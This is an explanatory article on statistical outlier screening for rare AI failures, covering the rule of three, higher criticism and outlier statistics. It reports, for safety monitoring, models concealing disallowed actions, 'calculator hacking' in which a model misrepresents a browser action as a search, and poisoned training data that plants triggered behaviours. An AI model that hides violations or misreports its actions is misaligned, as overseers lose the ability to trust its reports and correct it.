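# Finding rare, severe failures in model outputs and training data by screening for outliers

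## Why averages and small samples miss rare failures

Outlier screening searches a large collection for the few items that do not belong with the rest. The searcher scores every item by how unusual it is, works out what range the scores would fall in if nothing were wrong, and closely examines any item whose score falls outside that range. Researchers now apply this method to language models, the programs behind chat assistants and coding agents. They screen both the models' responses and the text developers train them on.

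The usual tests of a language model are poor at finding rare failures. Developers mostly report averages, such as the share of benchmark questions a model answers correctly, and they compute them on small sets. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (April 2026) reports that in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, earlier versions of the model took actions they appeared to recognise as disallowed and then tried to conceal them. A tester who read a thousand of those interactions at random would have had at most a 1% chance of finding a case.

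### Rarity, severity and the choice of item

Two independent quantities describe a rare severe failure: the affected fraction, written ε, which is the share of items that carry the failure, and the severity, which is how much harm one instance does. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) defines them separately. It gives each response a severity score and counts the response as a failure if the score reaches a chosen threshold. The probability of failure is then the chance that a random prompt leads to a failure. One of the paper's severity scores is response length. With the threshold at 20,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the paper estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a high reasoning setting reached it on about one prompt in 3,000, and GPT-5.4 on its "xhigh" setting on about one in 76. Responses that conceal a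 rule violation could do far more harm at the same rate than responses of this length, which waste money.

A model's failure rate is defined only for a particular population of inputs, so it depends on where the prompts come from. Eshra and colleagues generated their prompts artificially, and when they changed the generator, their estimate of the overrun rate for NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 fell from 54.5% to 0.9%.

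How rare a failure is also depends on what is counted as an item, which can be a single response, a prompt, the transcript of a long session, or a training example. Suppose an agent (a model that acts through software tools) makes an error on one action in 100,000, and a session consists of 200 actions. If the errors are independent, about one session in 500 contains a failure. The difference can be even larger between the share of training examples that are bad and the share of responses they affect. A few hundred poisoned examples, inserted to give the trained model an unwanted behaviour, may be a tiny fraction of the training set, but the behaviour may appear in nearly every response to the right cue.

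We can ask whether such a collection contains any affected items (detection), which items they are (identification), or how often the failure occurs (estimation). Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. Suppose a test flags an average of 1,000 items in a million when nothing is wrong, and today it flags 1,200. The count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 32, so an excess of 200 means that some items are almost certainly affected. But each flagged item has only a one-in-six chance of being one of them. Similarly, a tester who searches for a bad transcript and finds one has identified a failure without learning its rate. Eshra and colleagues make this criticism of automated red teaming, in which one program searches for prompts that make another fail. Estimation can begin before anyone has seen a failure.

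### The chance of seeing nothing

Let p be the fraction of the population that is affected. A randomly drawn item is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent random draws are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n.

If a failure occurs in a fraction p of outputs, the probability of seeing none in n independent samples is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs enough samples to bring this probability down to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0, and since ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small, n ≈ 3/p. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 outputs therefore requires about 300,000 samples.

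The same equation also gives an upper bound on p. If p were larger than 3/n, then n samples would include at least one failure at least 95% of the time. So if n samples contain no failures, 3/n is a 95% upper confidence bound on p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n. The middle column of the table gives the chance of missing a one-in-100,000 failure, and the right-hand column gives the upper bound on p when a sample of each size contains no failures.

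| Samples | Chance of seeing no failure when p is 1 in 100,000 | 95% upper bound on p after a clean sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 1 in 330 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 1 in 3,300 |
| 100,000 | 37% | 1 in 33,000 |
| 300,000 | 5% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 1 in 330,000 |

The row for 100,000 samples shows that a sample of this size misses a one-in-100,000 event more than a third of the time, which is more often than intuition suggests.

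Doctors have relied on the rule for decades. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and calls its origin unknown. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to calculate the bound instead of assuming that a technique is safe because no bad outcome has been recorded.

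The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, and treating it as an estimate can mislead. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that in drug safety, this practice can make side effects that nobody saw in the trials look more common than they are. Winkler, Smith and Fryback similarly warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that a bound chosen out of caution may backfire when it is used in a later prediction or decision. They favour a Bayesian approach, which starts from a prior distribution (a statement of which rates were plausible beforehand) and updates it on the data. They also want the prior to carry real information, because supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting answers. After 300,000 samples with no failures, for example, a uniform prior on the failure rate p gives a mean estimate of 1 in 300,000,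 while the Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral choice, gives 1 in 600,000. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 100,000. A developer who wants to know how high the failure rate could still be after a clean test should probably use the upper limit, but it would be the wrong number for ranking failures by expected harm.

The ceiling also holds only if whoever checks the samples recognises every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers who find a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. If a check flags only a share r of the affected items (its recall), the chance of a clean report is (1 − rp)^n and the ceiling rises to 3/(rn). With a grader that catches half of the failures, 300,000 outputs with none flagged support a ceiling of only 1 in 50,000.

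Independent samples can be hard to get. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) restricts its formula for the probability of failure-free runs to independent tasks. It excludes agentic and long-context work, where each step depends on earlier ones through memory or tools. A more common mistake is to draw many responses from a few prompts and treat them as independent.

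That mistake matters because failures cluster on particular inputs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, gave small models school arithmetic problems with varying names and numbers. In one problem about a juggler, roughly 82% of the errors made by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In an extreme case, a model might always fail on one prompt in 100,000 and never on any other. A tester who collects one response to each of 300,000 random prompts then has a 95% chance of finding the fault. Collecting 300 responses to each of 1,000 random prompts gives the same number of responses but only a 1% chance. Jones and colleagues therefore give each prompt its own elicitation probability, pᵢ, the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. The chance of at least one failure across n prompts becomes 1 − ∏(1 −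 pᵢ), which reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^n when every prompt has the same probability p.

Audits that allow for these difficulties cannot rule out rates as low as the rule of three suggests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 700,000 sampled items to check whether OpenAI's GPT-5.4 showed any new kind of misbehaviour in real use. They assumed that their audit would notice a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times in the sample, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds while keeping the overall chance of a miss at 5%. The lowest rate they could hope to rule out was then 0.00286%, or one in 35,000, which corresponds to an average of about 20 cases in the sample. The rule of three would have given one in 233,000, or an average of three cases. The figure of one in 35,000 also assumes that the audit never misses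 a behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample. The evidence for this is thin, because Williams and colleagues could point to only one earlier behaviour, a fairly common one, that the audit would have caught.

Estimating a failure rate takes far more data than catching a single failure. To estimate a failure probability p with a standard error of s, you need about p/s² samples. Kim and colleagues work this out for a failure rate of one in 100,000, which engineers call "five nines" of reliability because 99.999% of outputs are fine. At that rate, getting a standard error of one in a million, a tenth of the rate itself, takes about 10 million samples. Plain sampling is bad even at detecting a failure once its probability falls below 1/n, where n is the number of samples, as Wu and Hilton (2025) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Researchers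 have therefore developed methods that steer the sampling towards failures or extrapolate from near misses.

### How far a few failures move the mean

A tester whose sample contains failures can still miss them by averaging the scores. Suppose failures score 1 on average and ordinary outputs score 0, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 around each value. One output in 10,000 is a failure.

The failures then raise the mean score by 1/10,000, or 0.0001. The mean of n scores also varies by chance, with a standard error of 0.1/√n. A common threshold for taking a difference seriously is three standard errors, or 0.3/√n. For that to equal 0.0001, n must be 9 million scores.

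Failures are easier to detect when the same scores are examined one at a time. A failure scores ten standard deviations above the ordinary outputs. If the noise follows the normal distribution, an ordinary output crosses a threshold of 0.5 about once in 3.5 million. The tester only has to draw one failure to see it, which takes about 30,000 samples by the rule of three, 300 times fewer than detection from the mean requires. At 30,000 samples, the mean has moved by about a sixth of one standard error, too little to notice.

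The gap widens as failures get rarer. If a failure occurs at rate ε and raises the score by Δ against noise of standard deviation σ, detecting it from the mean takes about 9σ²/(ε²Δ²) samples, while counting clear outliers takes about 3/ε. When the failure becomes ten times rarer, counting takes ten times as many samples, or 300,000 in this example, and the mean takes a hundred times as many, or 900 million. If anything, this comparison understates the number of samples needed to use the mean. With the alarm set at three standard errors, a shift of exactly three standard errors triggers it only half of the time. The tester must also know a healthy model's mean score to within much less than 0.0001, and if that has to come from a second sample of equal size, each sample must double.

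Benchmark accuracy is a mean of this kind. Kim and colleagues compared two models on one arithmetic template and estimated failure rates of 0.0254% and 0.0614%. One model fails 2.4 times as often as the other, yet their accuracies are 99.97% and 99.94%. Deployed models misbehave at similar rates. In GPT-5.4's production traffic, Williams and colleagues measured 35.2 cases per 100,000 turns of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had run a search. If each case had lowered a quality score from 1 to 0, the average would have fallen by 0.00035. Their pre-release forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, about 21 times too low, and they attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

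### Scores, chance and false alarms

The example assumed an unusually large gap of ten standard deviations between affected and unaffected items. In practice their scores overlap, so a tester needs to estimate how high an unaffected item can score by chance.

An outlier score measures how unusual an item is compared with a reference set. It might be the length of a response, or how improbable its wording is under a second language model. A null model describes how the scores would be distributed if no item were affected. An item's p-value is the probability, under the null model, of a score at least as extreme as the one observed. If 1% of unaffected items would score at least as high as this one, its p-value is 0.01.

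If the null model is right, flagging every item with a p-value of 0.01 or less therefore flags 1% of the unaffected items. The false positive rate is this share of unaffected items that get flagged. Recall is the share of affected items that get flagged. Precision is the share of flagged items that are affected, which is how often someone reading the flagged items finds an affected one.

If a million outputs include ten failures, a detector with 50% recall and a 1% false positive rate will catch five of them and also flag about 10,000 outputs that are not failures. Its precision is about one real failure per 2,000 flags, so a reviewer who checks the first hundred flags will almost certainly find no real failures and may well stop.

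The number of flags is not even enough to tell whether any failures are present. When there are none, it varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 100, so five extra flags can't be distinguished from chance variation.

The formula behind the example is

precision = rε / (rε + f(1 − ε)),

where r is the recall and f the false positive rate. For half of the flags to be real, f has to come down to about rε, which here is 5 in a million. Doubling the recall to a perfect 100% would only raise precision from one in 2,000 to one in 1,000. Computer-security researchers met this problem early in software that watches a network for break-ins. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed that under reasonable assumptions the false alarm rate is what limits such a system, and that it may have to be unattainably low. The fallacy in his title is to judge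 a detector by its error rates while forgetting how rare the thing it looks for is.

A million unaffected items will produce about 10,000 p-values below 0.01, about 100 below 0.0001 and, on average, one below 0.000001. A p-value of 0.0001 would therefore be strong evidence about a single output picked in advance, but it is no evidence of a failure when it is the smallest found in a search through a million outputs. For one failure to stand out among a million items, its p-value has to be around one in a million or smaller. The null model also has to be accurate that far into the tail, where there is hardly any data to check it against.

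A weak detector can still be useful as a first stage. This one has cut a million outputs to about 10,000, among which failures are fifty times more common than before. Suppose a slower, more careful check with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% then examines each flagged output. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, it passes on four or five real failures and about 100 false alarms, which one person can read in an afternoon. That independence is doubtful, since an output that one automated check flags as odd is often flagged by another. The second stage also can't recover the five failures that the first stage missed.

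The second check also has to assess whether an item is harmful, because an outlier score measures only how unusual it is. Unusual items are mostly harmless, such as a request in a rare language, a long table of numbers, or someone playing a word game. Williams and colleagues found a similar problem in a related task, when they had GPT-5.2 label conversations as real use or as tests of the model. It labelled 5.38% of production conversations as tests, but many of these appeared to come from users trying the model out or asking for help with school assignments, which look like test questions.

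Harmful items can also look ordinary. In the juggling problem of Kim and colleagues, 2/7 of 84 golf balls are blue, which makes 24. The model set out the steps in the normal way but answered 12. A score based on the solution's wording or length would have given little sign of the error, and the same is true of a wrong drug dose in a fluent, courteous reply. A person or another model must still judge whether each flagged item is harmful, but a failure that resembles ordinary output isn't flagged and so doesn't receive that second check.

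## 2004 to 2008: statistical tests for effects confined to a few samples

A threshold on individual scores catches failures that score far above everything else. Affected items that score only two or three standard deviations above the rest are harder to find, because in a collection of a million, a thousand or more ordinary items score just as high, so a single high score isn't enough to identify a failure. But the affected items still add to the number of high scores, and a large enough surplus shows that something is wrong. In 2004 two statisticians at Stanford published a test for such a surplus and showed how faint it can be before no test can detect it. Over the next four years, cancer researchers built tests for a related problem, in which a gene is overactive in only some of the patients.

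### A few raised scores in a long list

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, studied a simple version of the problem. A tester has N independent scores and must decide from them alone whether something is wrong. If nothing is wrong, every score comes from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). If something is wrong, a fraction ε of the scores comes from a normal distribution with the same spread and a higher mean, μ. Statisticians call this second case a sparse mixture. One use they had in mind was the early detection of a biological attack, when a few districts report slightly more symptoms than usual but no district looks alarming yet.

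How hard this is depends on ε and μ together with N, so the theory ties all three together:

ε = N^(−β) and μ = √(2r log N).

The logarithm is natural. A larger β means fewer affected items, and a larger r means a stronger shift (r does not stand for recall here). For a million scores, β = 2/3 gives 100 affected items, β = 5/6 gives ten, and r = 1 gives a shift of 5.3 standard deviations.

The interesting cases have β between 1/2 and 1 and r between 0 and 1. At β = 1/2, which is 1,000 affected items in a million, the affected items raise the average of all the scores by μ standard errors. If they are rarer, they raise the average by less, and it soon becomes useless for detecting them. At r = 1, a typical affected item scores about as high as the highest of the N unaffected ones, so stronger effects are easy to see.

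### Higher criticism

Donoho and Jin's test extends an idea that the statistician John Tukey taught at Princeton in 1976. Tukey described a young psychologist who runs 250 tests and finds 11 significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. He proposed a second test, which he called higher criticism, on the whole set of results. It takes the share of results that are significant at 5%, subtracts 0.05, and divides by the standard deviation that this share would have if there were no real effects. A value of 2 or more suggests that the results include some real effects, but the psychologist's results give a value of about −0.4.

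The same calculation works at any significance level. For the earlier example of 1,200 flags where chance would produce 1,000, the result is 6.3.

Tukey fixed the level at 5%. Donoho and Jin calculate the surplus at every level up to some limit and keep the largest value. The tester converts each score to a p-value and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, so that p(1) is the smallest and p(i) the i-th smallest. The statistic is

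HC = the maximum, over i from 1 to α₀N, of √N × (i/N − p(i)) / √(p(i) × (1 − p(i))).

Here i/N is the share of items whose p-values are no larger than p(i). If no item is affected, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the expected share is p(i), and i/N − p(i) is the surplus of small p-values. The square root in the denominator, divided by √N, is the standard deviation of the share under the null model. The limit α₀, often 1/2, restricts the search to the smaller p-values.

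Searching over many significance levels makes a large value more likely to arise by chance, so the threshold has to be higher than Tukey's 2. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, simulated collections with no affected items 100,000 times. For 125,000 scores, a slightly modified version of the statistic exceeded 3.30 in 5% of the runs. For 1,000 scores, the 5% threshold was 3.17, so it hardly depends on the size of the collection.

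The search matters because the surplus is usually clearest at p-values that are small but not the smallest. Donoho and Jin used a million scores in one of their 2004 simulations, with 1,000 of them shifted by 2.04 standard deviations. The table shows what a tester can expect above four thresholds in that case.

| Threshold | Scores above it if nothing is wrong | Surplus from affected items | Surplus in standard deviations |
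|---|---|---|---|
| 2.04 | 20,700 | 479 | 3.4 |
| 3.50 | 233 | 72 | 4.7 |
| 4.08 | 23 | 21 | 4.4 |
| 4.75 | 1 | 3.4 | 3.3 |

Half of the affected items score above 2.04, but so do more than 20,000 ordinary items. As the threshold rises, ordinary scores thin out faster than affected ones, and the surplus becomes clearer. Beyond a certain point, too few scores of either kind remain to show a surplus. Donoho and Jin prove that for very large N and r below 1/4, the best threshold is twice the shift, even though few affected items reach it. For stronger shifts, the best threshold is near √(2 log N). In this example, with a million scores, it is about 3.5 (a p-value of 0.0002), somewhat lower than the theory gives. A tester who doesn't know the shift can't choose the best threshold in advance, so the test takes the maximum over thresholds instead.

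The original statistic is too sensitive to the smallest p-values. In one collection out of a hundred, the smallest of N p-values falls below 0.01/N by chance, and its term in the formula is then about 10. A tester who wants a false alarm rate of 1% would therefore have to set the threshold near 10. The modified version leaves out terms with p(i) below 1/N, which lowers the threshold to about 4.

This repair can make the test miss a single catastrophic output. Suppose one of a million items has a p-value of 10⁻¹² and all the others are ordinary. The original statistic jumps to 1,000, but the modified version barely changes, because it skips that item's own term and one extra item creates no visible surplus of small p-values at any other level. A tester who uses the modified version should check the smallest p-value separately.

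### The detection boundary

Yuri Ingster, and later Jin independently, had already found how strong a shift must be for any test to detect it. The required value of r is

ρ(β) = β − 1/2 for β between 1/2 and 3/4,

ρ(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))² for β between 3/4 and 1.

When N is large, the best test makes almost no errors if r is greater than ρ(β). If r is smaller, every test's false alarm rate and miss rate add up to nearly 1, which is no better than guessing. The best test is the likelihood ratio test, which compares how probable the scores are under the two situations and requires knowing ε and μ. Donoho and Jin's main result is that higher criticism succeeds whenever r is above the same boundary, without requiring either value.

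For a million scores, √(2 log N) is 5.26. With 100 affected items, β is 2/3 and ρ is 1/6, so detection needs a shift of 5.26 × √(1/6), or about 2.1 standard deviations. With ten affected items, β is 5/6 and ρ is 0.35, so the shift has to be about 3.1 standard deviations.

Identifying which items are affected requires a much stronger effect than detecting that some are. *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* (2014) maps the values of β and r at which each task becomes possible. Finding nearly all of the affected items with few errors is possible only if r exceeds β. For a million scores, that means a shift of about 4.3 if 100 items are affected and about 4.8 if ten are.

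An example with 100 affected items shows the gap between detection and identification. If their scores are shifted by 4.3 and the searcher flags every score above 4.3, this catches 50 affected items and about nine unaffected ones. If the shift is only 2.1, the same threshold catches one or two affected items, along with the same nine false alarms. Lowering the threshold would catch more affected items but also flag thousands of unaffected ones.

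Finding every affected item without a single error is harder still. Gao and Stoev (2018), in *Fundamental Limits of Exact Support Recovery in High Dimensions*, prove that this task has its own boundary, below which no method that flags scores above a threshold can succeed, even for many kinds of dependent scores. Such a method succeeds only if the lowest affected score exceeds the highest unaffected one. With normal scores, the highest of a million unaffected scores is around 5.3 by the same approximation. The lowest of 100 affected scores is about 3.0 below their mean, so that mean must be at least about 8.3.

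| Scores | Affected items | Shift needed to detect that some are affected | Shift needed to find most of them | Shift needed to find all without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 7.4 |
| 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 9.4 |
| 10,000,000 | 100 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 8.7 |

The lower two rows have the same affected fractions as the upper two, in a collection ten times larger. Detection gets easier, but finding most of the affected items doesn't, because the shift it requires (r = β) is √(2 log(1/ε)), which doesn't depend on N. A developer who collects ten times as much traffic can therefore detect a fainter failure that occurs at the same rate. To get better at picking out the transcripts that contain it, the developer needs a score that separates affected and unaffected transcripts more widely.

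Higher criticism also adds little when the affected items are very rare. Donoho and Jin show that a test using only the highest score has the boundary (1 − √(1 − β))² throughout, which is the best possible for β of 3/4 or more. In a million scores, that means about 30 affected items or fewer. With 100 affected items, the highest-score test needs a shift of 2.2, compared with 2.1 for higher criticism. The advantage of higher criticism grows as the number of affected items rises towards 1,000. Procedures that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items, have the same boundary as the highest-score test. Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values by adding up their logarithms, fails over the whole range because it sums over all the items.

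These thresholds hold in the limit of large N, and a million is not large enough for them to be accurate. With 100 affected items and a shift of 2.1, about nine unaffected scores exceed 4.3 by chance, with a standard deviation of about three. The affected items add an average of 1.6, which is too few to detect. With a shift of 3, an average of 3.4 unaffected scores and 6.7 affected ones exceed 4.5. The surplus is then 3.6 standard deviations, slightly more than the required 3.3 or so. The shift therefore realistically needs to be closer to 3 than to 2.1.

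Donoho and Jin warned in 2004 that the sample sizes needed near the boundary "can become enormous". They calculated one case with β = 1/2, where the theoretical threshold for r is zero, and r = 0.05. For a million scores, this means 1,000 items shifted by 1.2. The expected surplus was 1.6 standard deviations, below their rough cutoff of 2.3, and it was still below the cutoff at ten billion scores.

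### When the null model is wrong

These tests assume that the tester knows exactly how unaffected items score. In a large collection, even a tiny error in that assumption can produce a convincing surplus of high scores. Suppose that none of a million items is affected, but their scores have a standard deviation of 1.01 and the tester assumes 1. About 1,800 more scores than expected will exceed 1.6, while the standard deviation of that count is only 228. The higher criticism statistic will be about 8, and the tester will report affected items that don't exist. Searching only among p-values below 0.0001 helps, because the same error produces a surplus of only about 1.5 standard deviations there. It wouldn't protect against a null model that is wrong in the far tail.

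Donoho and Jin encountered this problem in their 2015 review when they tested whether any of 3,571 genes differed in activity between two types of leukaemia, using data from 38 patients. The textbook null distribution often fits such data badly, so they followed a suggestion by Bradley Efron and rescaled the scores by their own observed mean and standard deviation. The higher criticism statistic was then 6.1. Comparing this with simulated normal scores gave a p-value of about 0.00005. When they instead built the null from the data, by shuffling each gene's values among the patients 1,000 times, the p-value was about 0.01, which is 200 times as large. Either p-value would persuade most researchers here, but a result with a simulated p-value of 0.001 might no longer have been significant under the shuffled null. Even 0.01 could be too low, because shuffling each gene separately destroys any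 correlation between genes.

Correlation between scores makes surpluses look more significant than they are. If a million outputs consisted of 100,000 sets of ten near-copies, the number above any threshold would vary by chance about three times as much as it would for independent outputs, so a surplus that appeared to be four standard deviations would really be only 1.3 standard deviations. The 2015 review reports that higher criticism can perform poorly on strongly correlated scores. When the correlations are known, a version called innovated higher criticism transforms the scores before testing them, and can even use the correlations to improve detection.

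Some items can also provide more evidence than others. In *Thresholding the Higher Criticism Test Statistic for Optimality in a Heterogeneous Setting*, Chan (2023) studies how to compare two large tables of counts, where cells with higher totals can reveal smaller differences. Applying higher criticism to all the cells is then no longer optimal, because the uninformative cells add noise. Chan restores optimality by calculating the statistic only on cells whose totals exceed a cut-off, repeating this for different cut-offs, and taking the largest value. Transcripts of very different lengths might need the same treatment.

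Finally, higher criticism needs a single p-value for each item. Kotekal (2021), in *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection*, points out that when each item consists of many measurements or has internal structure, it is unclear whether one can reduce it to one number without losing relevant information. The limits in the table therefore apply to a given score, and a different score computed from the same outputs could do better or worse.

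### Two groups in which only a few members differ

Cancer researchers in the same years had many variables and few samples. A microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes in a piece of tissue. Researchers compare tumours with normal tissue to find genes that the disease has switched on, but a given mutation may occur in only a minority of the tumours. A comparison of two versions of a language model has the same structure. Each gene corresponds to a measured property of an output, such as its length or the number of files it deletes. The normal tissue corresponds to outputs of the old version and the tumours to outputs of the new one.

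The usual tool is the t-statistic. With x for values in the reference group and y for values in the other group, it is

t = (mean of y − mean of x) / s,

where s is the standard error of the difference, estimated from the spread within the groups. This fails for two reasons when few members are affected. The unaffected members dilute the difference in means, and the affected members inflate s. Suppose there are 100 tumours and 100 normal samples, and a gene is overactive in five of the tumours. However high those five values go, t can't get much beyond 2.3, because raising them increases the numerator and the denominator together. Among 10,000 genes with no difference at all, more than 100 would reach that value by chance.

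In 2005 Tomlins and colleagues proposed cancer outlier profile analysis, or COPA, which replaces the mean with a high percentile. Mori, Oura and colleagues (2013), in *Cancer Outlier Analysis Based on Mixture Modeling of Gene Expression Data*, give the formula for it and its successors. For each gene,

COPA = (q_r(y) − med) / mad.

Here q_r(y) is the r-th percentile of the tumour values, with r usually 75, 90 or 95, and med is the median of all the samples together. The scale, mad, is the median distance of all the samples from med, multiplied by 1.4826 so that it equals the standard deviation when the data are normal. A few extreme values hardly move a median, so they inflate mad much less than they inflate s.

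COPA became known because it led to the discovery of a rearrangement of the gene ERG in prostate cancer. *Detecting Cancer Outlier Genes with Potential Rearrangement Using Gene Expression Data* (Alshalalfa, Bismar and Alhajj, 2012) explains that part of another gene, TMPRSS2, replaces the start of ERG and makes ERG overactive. In that paper's data, a standard relative of the t-test failed to identify ERG as an outlier gene. The discovery shows the value of looking beyond the mean, but it isn't evidence that COPA can find an effect in 1% of samples, because the rearrangement occurs in about half of prostate cancers.

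COPA can't detect an effect confined to fewer than 10% of the tumours when it uses the 90th percentile, because that percentile stays within the range of the unaffected values however extreme the affected ones are. A failure in one output out of 100,000 would leave the percentile practically unchanged. Alshalalfa and colleagues found such a limit when they simulated genes that were overactive in only two or five samples. With more than 50 tumours in the data, most existing methods ranked these genes at the bottom. The simulation used COPA with the 80th percentile, which can't detect an effect in less than a fifth of the tumours.

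The outlier sum, which Tibshirani and Hastie introduced in 2006, adds up all the extreme values instead of reading off one:

OS = the sum of (y − med) / mad over every tumour value y greater than q₇₅ + IQR.

The quartile q₇₅ and the interquartile range IQR (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) come from all the samples together. For normal data, the cut-off is about two standard deviations above the median. A single extreme value can now raise the statistic, whatever share of the group is affected.

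Pooling the two groups causes trouble when many tumours are affected, because their high values push up the cut-off. Wu's outlier robust t-statistic, from 2007, therefore takes the median and the cut-off from the normal samples alone:

ORT = the sum of (y − med_x) / mad* over every tumour value y greater than q₇₅(x) + IQR(x).

The scale mad* is based on each sample's distance from the median of its own group. In simulations by Mori and colleagues, the outlier sum lost much of its power when half of the tumours were affected, while the outlier robust t-statistic did not. This difference hardly matters for rare failures, because a few affected outputs barely change a quartile.

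Both sums use a cut-off that nobody has justified. Lian (2008), in *MOST*, removed it by trying every possible number of affected samples. MOST stands for maximum ordered subset t-statistics. The method sorts the tumour values from highest to lowest and calculates

MOST = the maximum, over k, of [(the sum of (y − med_x) / mad* over the k highest values) − μ_k] / σ_k.

The k highest values in any sample are selected for being high, so a large sum is not evidence of an effect by itself. Lian subtracts μ_k, the mean this sum would have if all the values were standard normal, and divides by σ_k, the corresponding standard deviation. This makes the sums for different k comparable. Higher criticism is similar. It also compares the upper part of the data with what chance would produce, tries every cutoff and keeps the largest standardised excess.

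The outlier sum's fixed cut-off becomes a serious weakness in large groups. Among 10,000 new outputs, some of them raised by five standard deviations, about 215 ordinary outputs exceed the cut-off by chance. Their contribution varies so much that it takes around 21 affected outputs to raise the sum by three of its standard deviations. A plain sum of all the values needs 60. Counting only values above 4 would give 0.3 by chance on average, so three or four affected outputs would be noticeable. The outlier sum suits the groups of a few dozen it was designed for, but MOST can select a small k and so should work better on large collections of outputs.

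No method was clearly best in simulations. Lian compared 20 tumours with 20 normal samples, shifting expression in only a few of the tumours. With a shift of four standard deviations, MOST outperformed COPA, the outlier robust t-statistic and the t-test, and only the outlier sum was competitive. With a shift of two, all five methods performed similarly, though the t-test was the worst. With a shift of one, none did much better than chance. Lian also tried to estimate the number of affected samples from the best k, without success. Mori and colleagues simulated 10,000 genes with up to 100 samples in each group, and found MOST and the outlier robust t-statistic about equal. Their own method, which estimates the probability that each sample is an outlier by pooling information across all the genes, generally did better. They studied affected shares of 10% or more, and a single affected tumour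 in Lian's groups is already 5%, so neither set of simulations provides much evidence about rarer effects.

Results on real data are mixed. Hellwig, Hengstler and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of scores for bimodality of gene expression distributions*, adapted the outlier sum to a single group by defining outliers relative to the group's own quartiles. In data from 194 breast cancer patients, the genes with the highest scores predicted how long patients stayed free of the disease far more often than expected by chance. They calculated the scores without using survival data, so this is good evidence that the outliers reflected something real.

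Gaykalova, Zizkova and colleagues (2017), in *Integrative computational analysis of transcriptional and epigenetic alterations*, used an outlier statistic to select 76 genes in head and neck cancer. An ordinary t-test also found a significant difference for 70 of them, so the outlier statistic may have added little, possibly because the earlier outlier scores also rank genes highly when they are raised in every tumour, as Alshalalfa and colleagues point out. A high score therefore doesn't show that an effect is confined to a few samples, and a developer who gets one still has to look at the individual outputs.

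### Nulls made by shuffling the labels

The distribution of these statistics depends on the shape of the data, which researchers seldom know, so they often estimate the null distribution from the data by shuffling the group labels. If the groups don't differ, it is arbitrary which samples are labelled "tumour". Researchers shuffle the labels at random many times and recalculate the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the statistic is at least as large as the original. This method doesn't assume that the data are normally distributed. Applying the same shuffle to every gene also preserves the correlations between genes.

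The number of shuffles limits how small a p-value can be. Alshalalfa and colleagues shuffled the labels 100 times and kept genes with p-values below 0.001. A hundred shuffles of one gene are too few to distinguish a p-value of 0.001 from one of 0.01, so that threshold means little unless they pooled the shuffled scores of many genes. Hellwig and colleagues used 100,000 shuffles for their survival test because the usual approximation is inaccurate when one of the groups has fewer than five patients.

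The sizes of the groups impose a more basic limit, which more shuffling can't overcome. Suppose a developer has 20 outputs from a new version of a model and 20 reference outputs from the old one. Two of the 40 have extreme scores, and both come from the new version. A random shuffle puts both in the new group with probability 20/40 × 19/39, or about 0.24. That is the p-value whether the two outputs score five standard deviations above the rest or 500, because it depends only on which group they fall in.

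More reference outputs solve the problem. With 20 new outputs and 2,000 reference outputs, the chance that both extreme values land in the new group is 20/2,020 × 19/2,019, or about 0.0001. In general, with R reference outputs for every new one, k extreme values that are all new give a p-value of about 1/(R + 1)^k. Enlarging both groups equally doesn't help. With a million outputs from each version, two extreme values that are both new still give a p-value of 0.25, and ten give 0.001.

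The requirement becomes much stricter when the developer compares many properties at once. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 10,000 properties at 5%, each property needs a p-value of 0.000005 or less. With 20 outputs in each group, at least 14 of the new ones would have to be extreme, and a failure that common is not rare. With 2,000 reference outputs, three extreme new outputs would be enough. Methods from 2021 onwards use a large set of reference items, the calibration set, to calculate a p-value for each new item.

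Shuffling also requires the two groups to differ only in the version of the model. If the new outputs answer harder prompts, a small p-value may reflect the prompts. If each prompt has several responses, the developer should shuffle whole prompts, because responses to the same prompt tend to fail together. The p-value measures only whether extreme outputs are more common in the new version, so it won't reveal dangerous responses that both versions produce equally often.

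## 2018 to 2023: finding planted training examples by their internal representations

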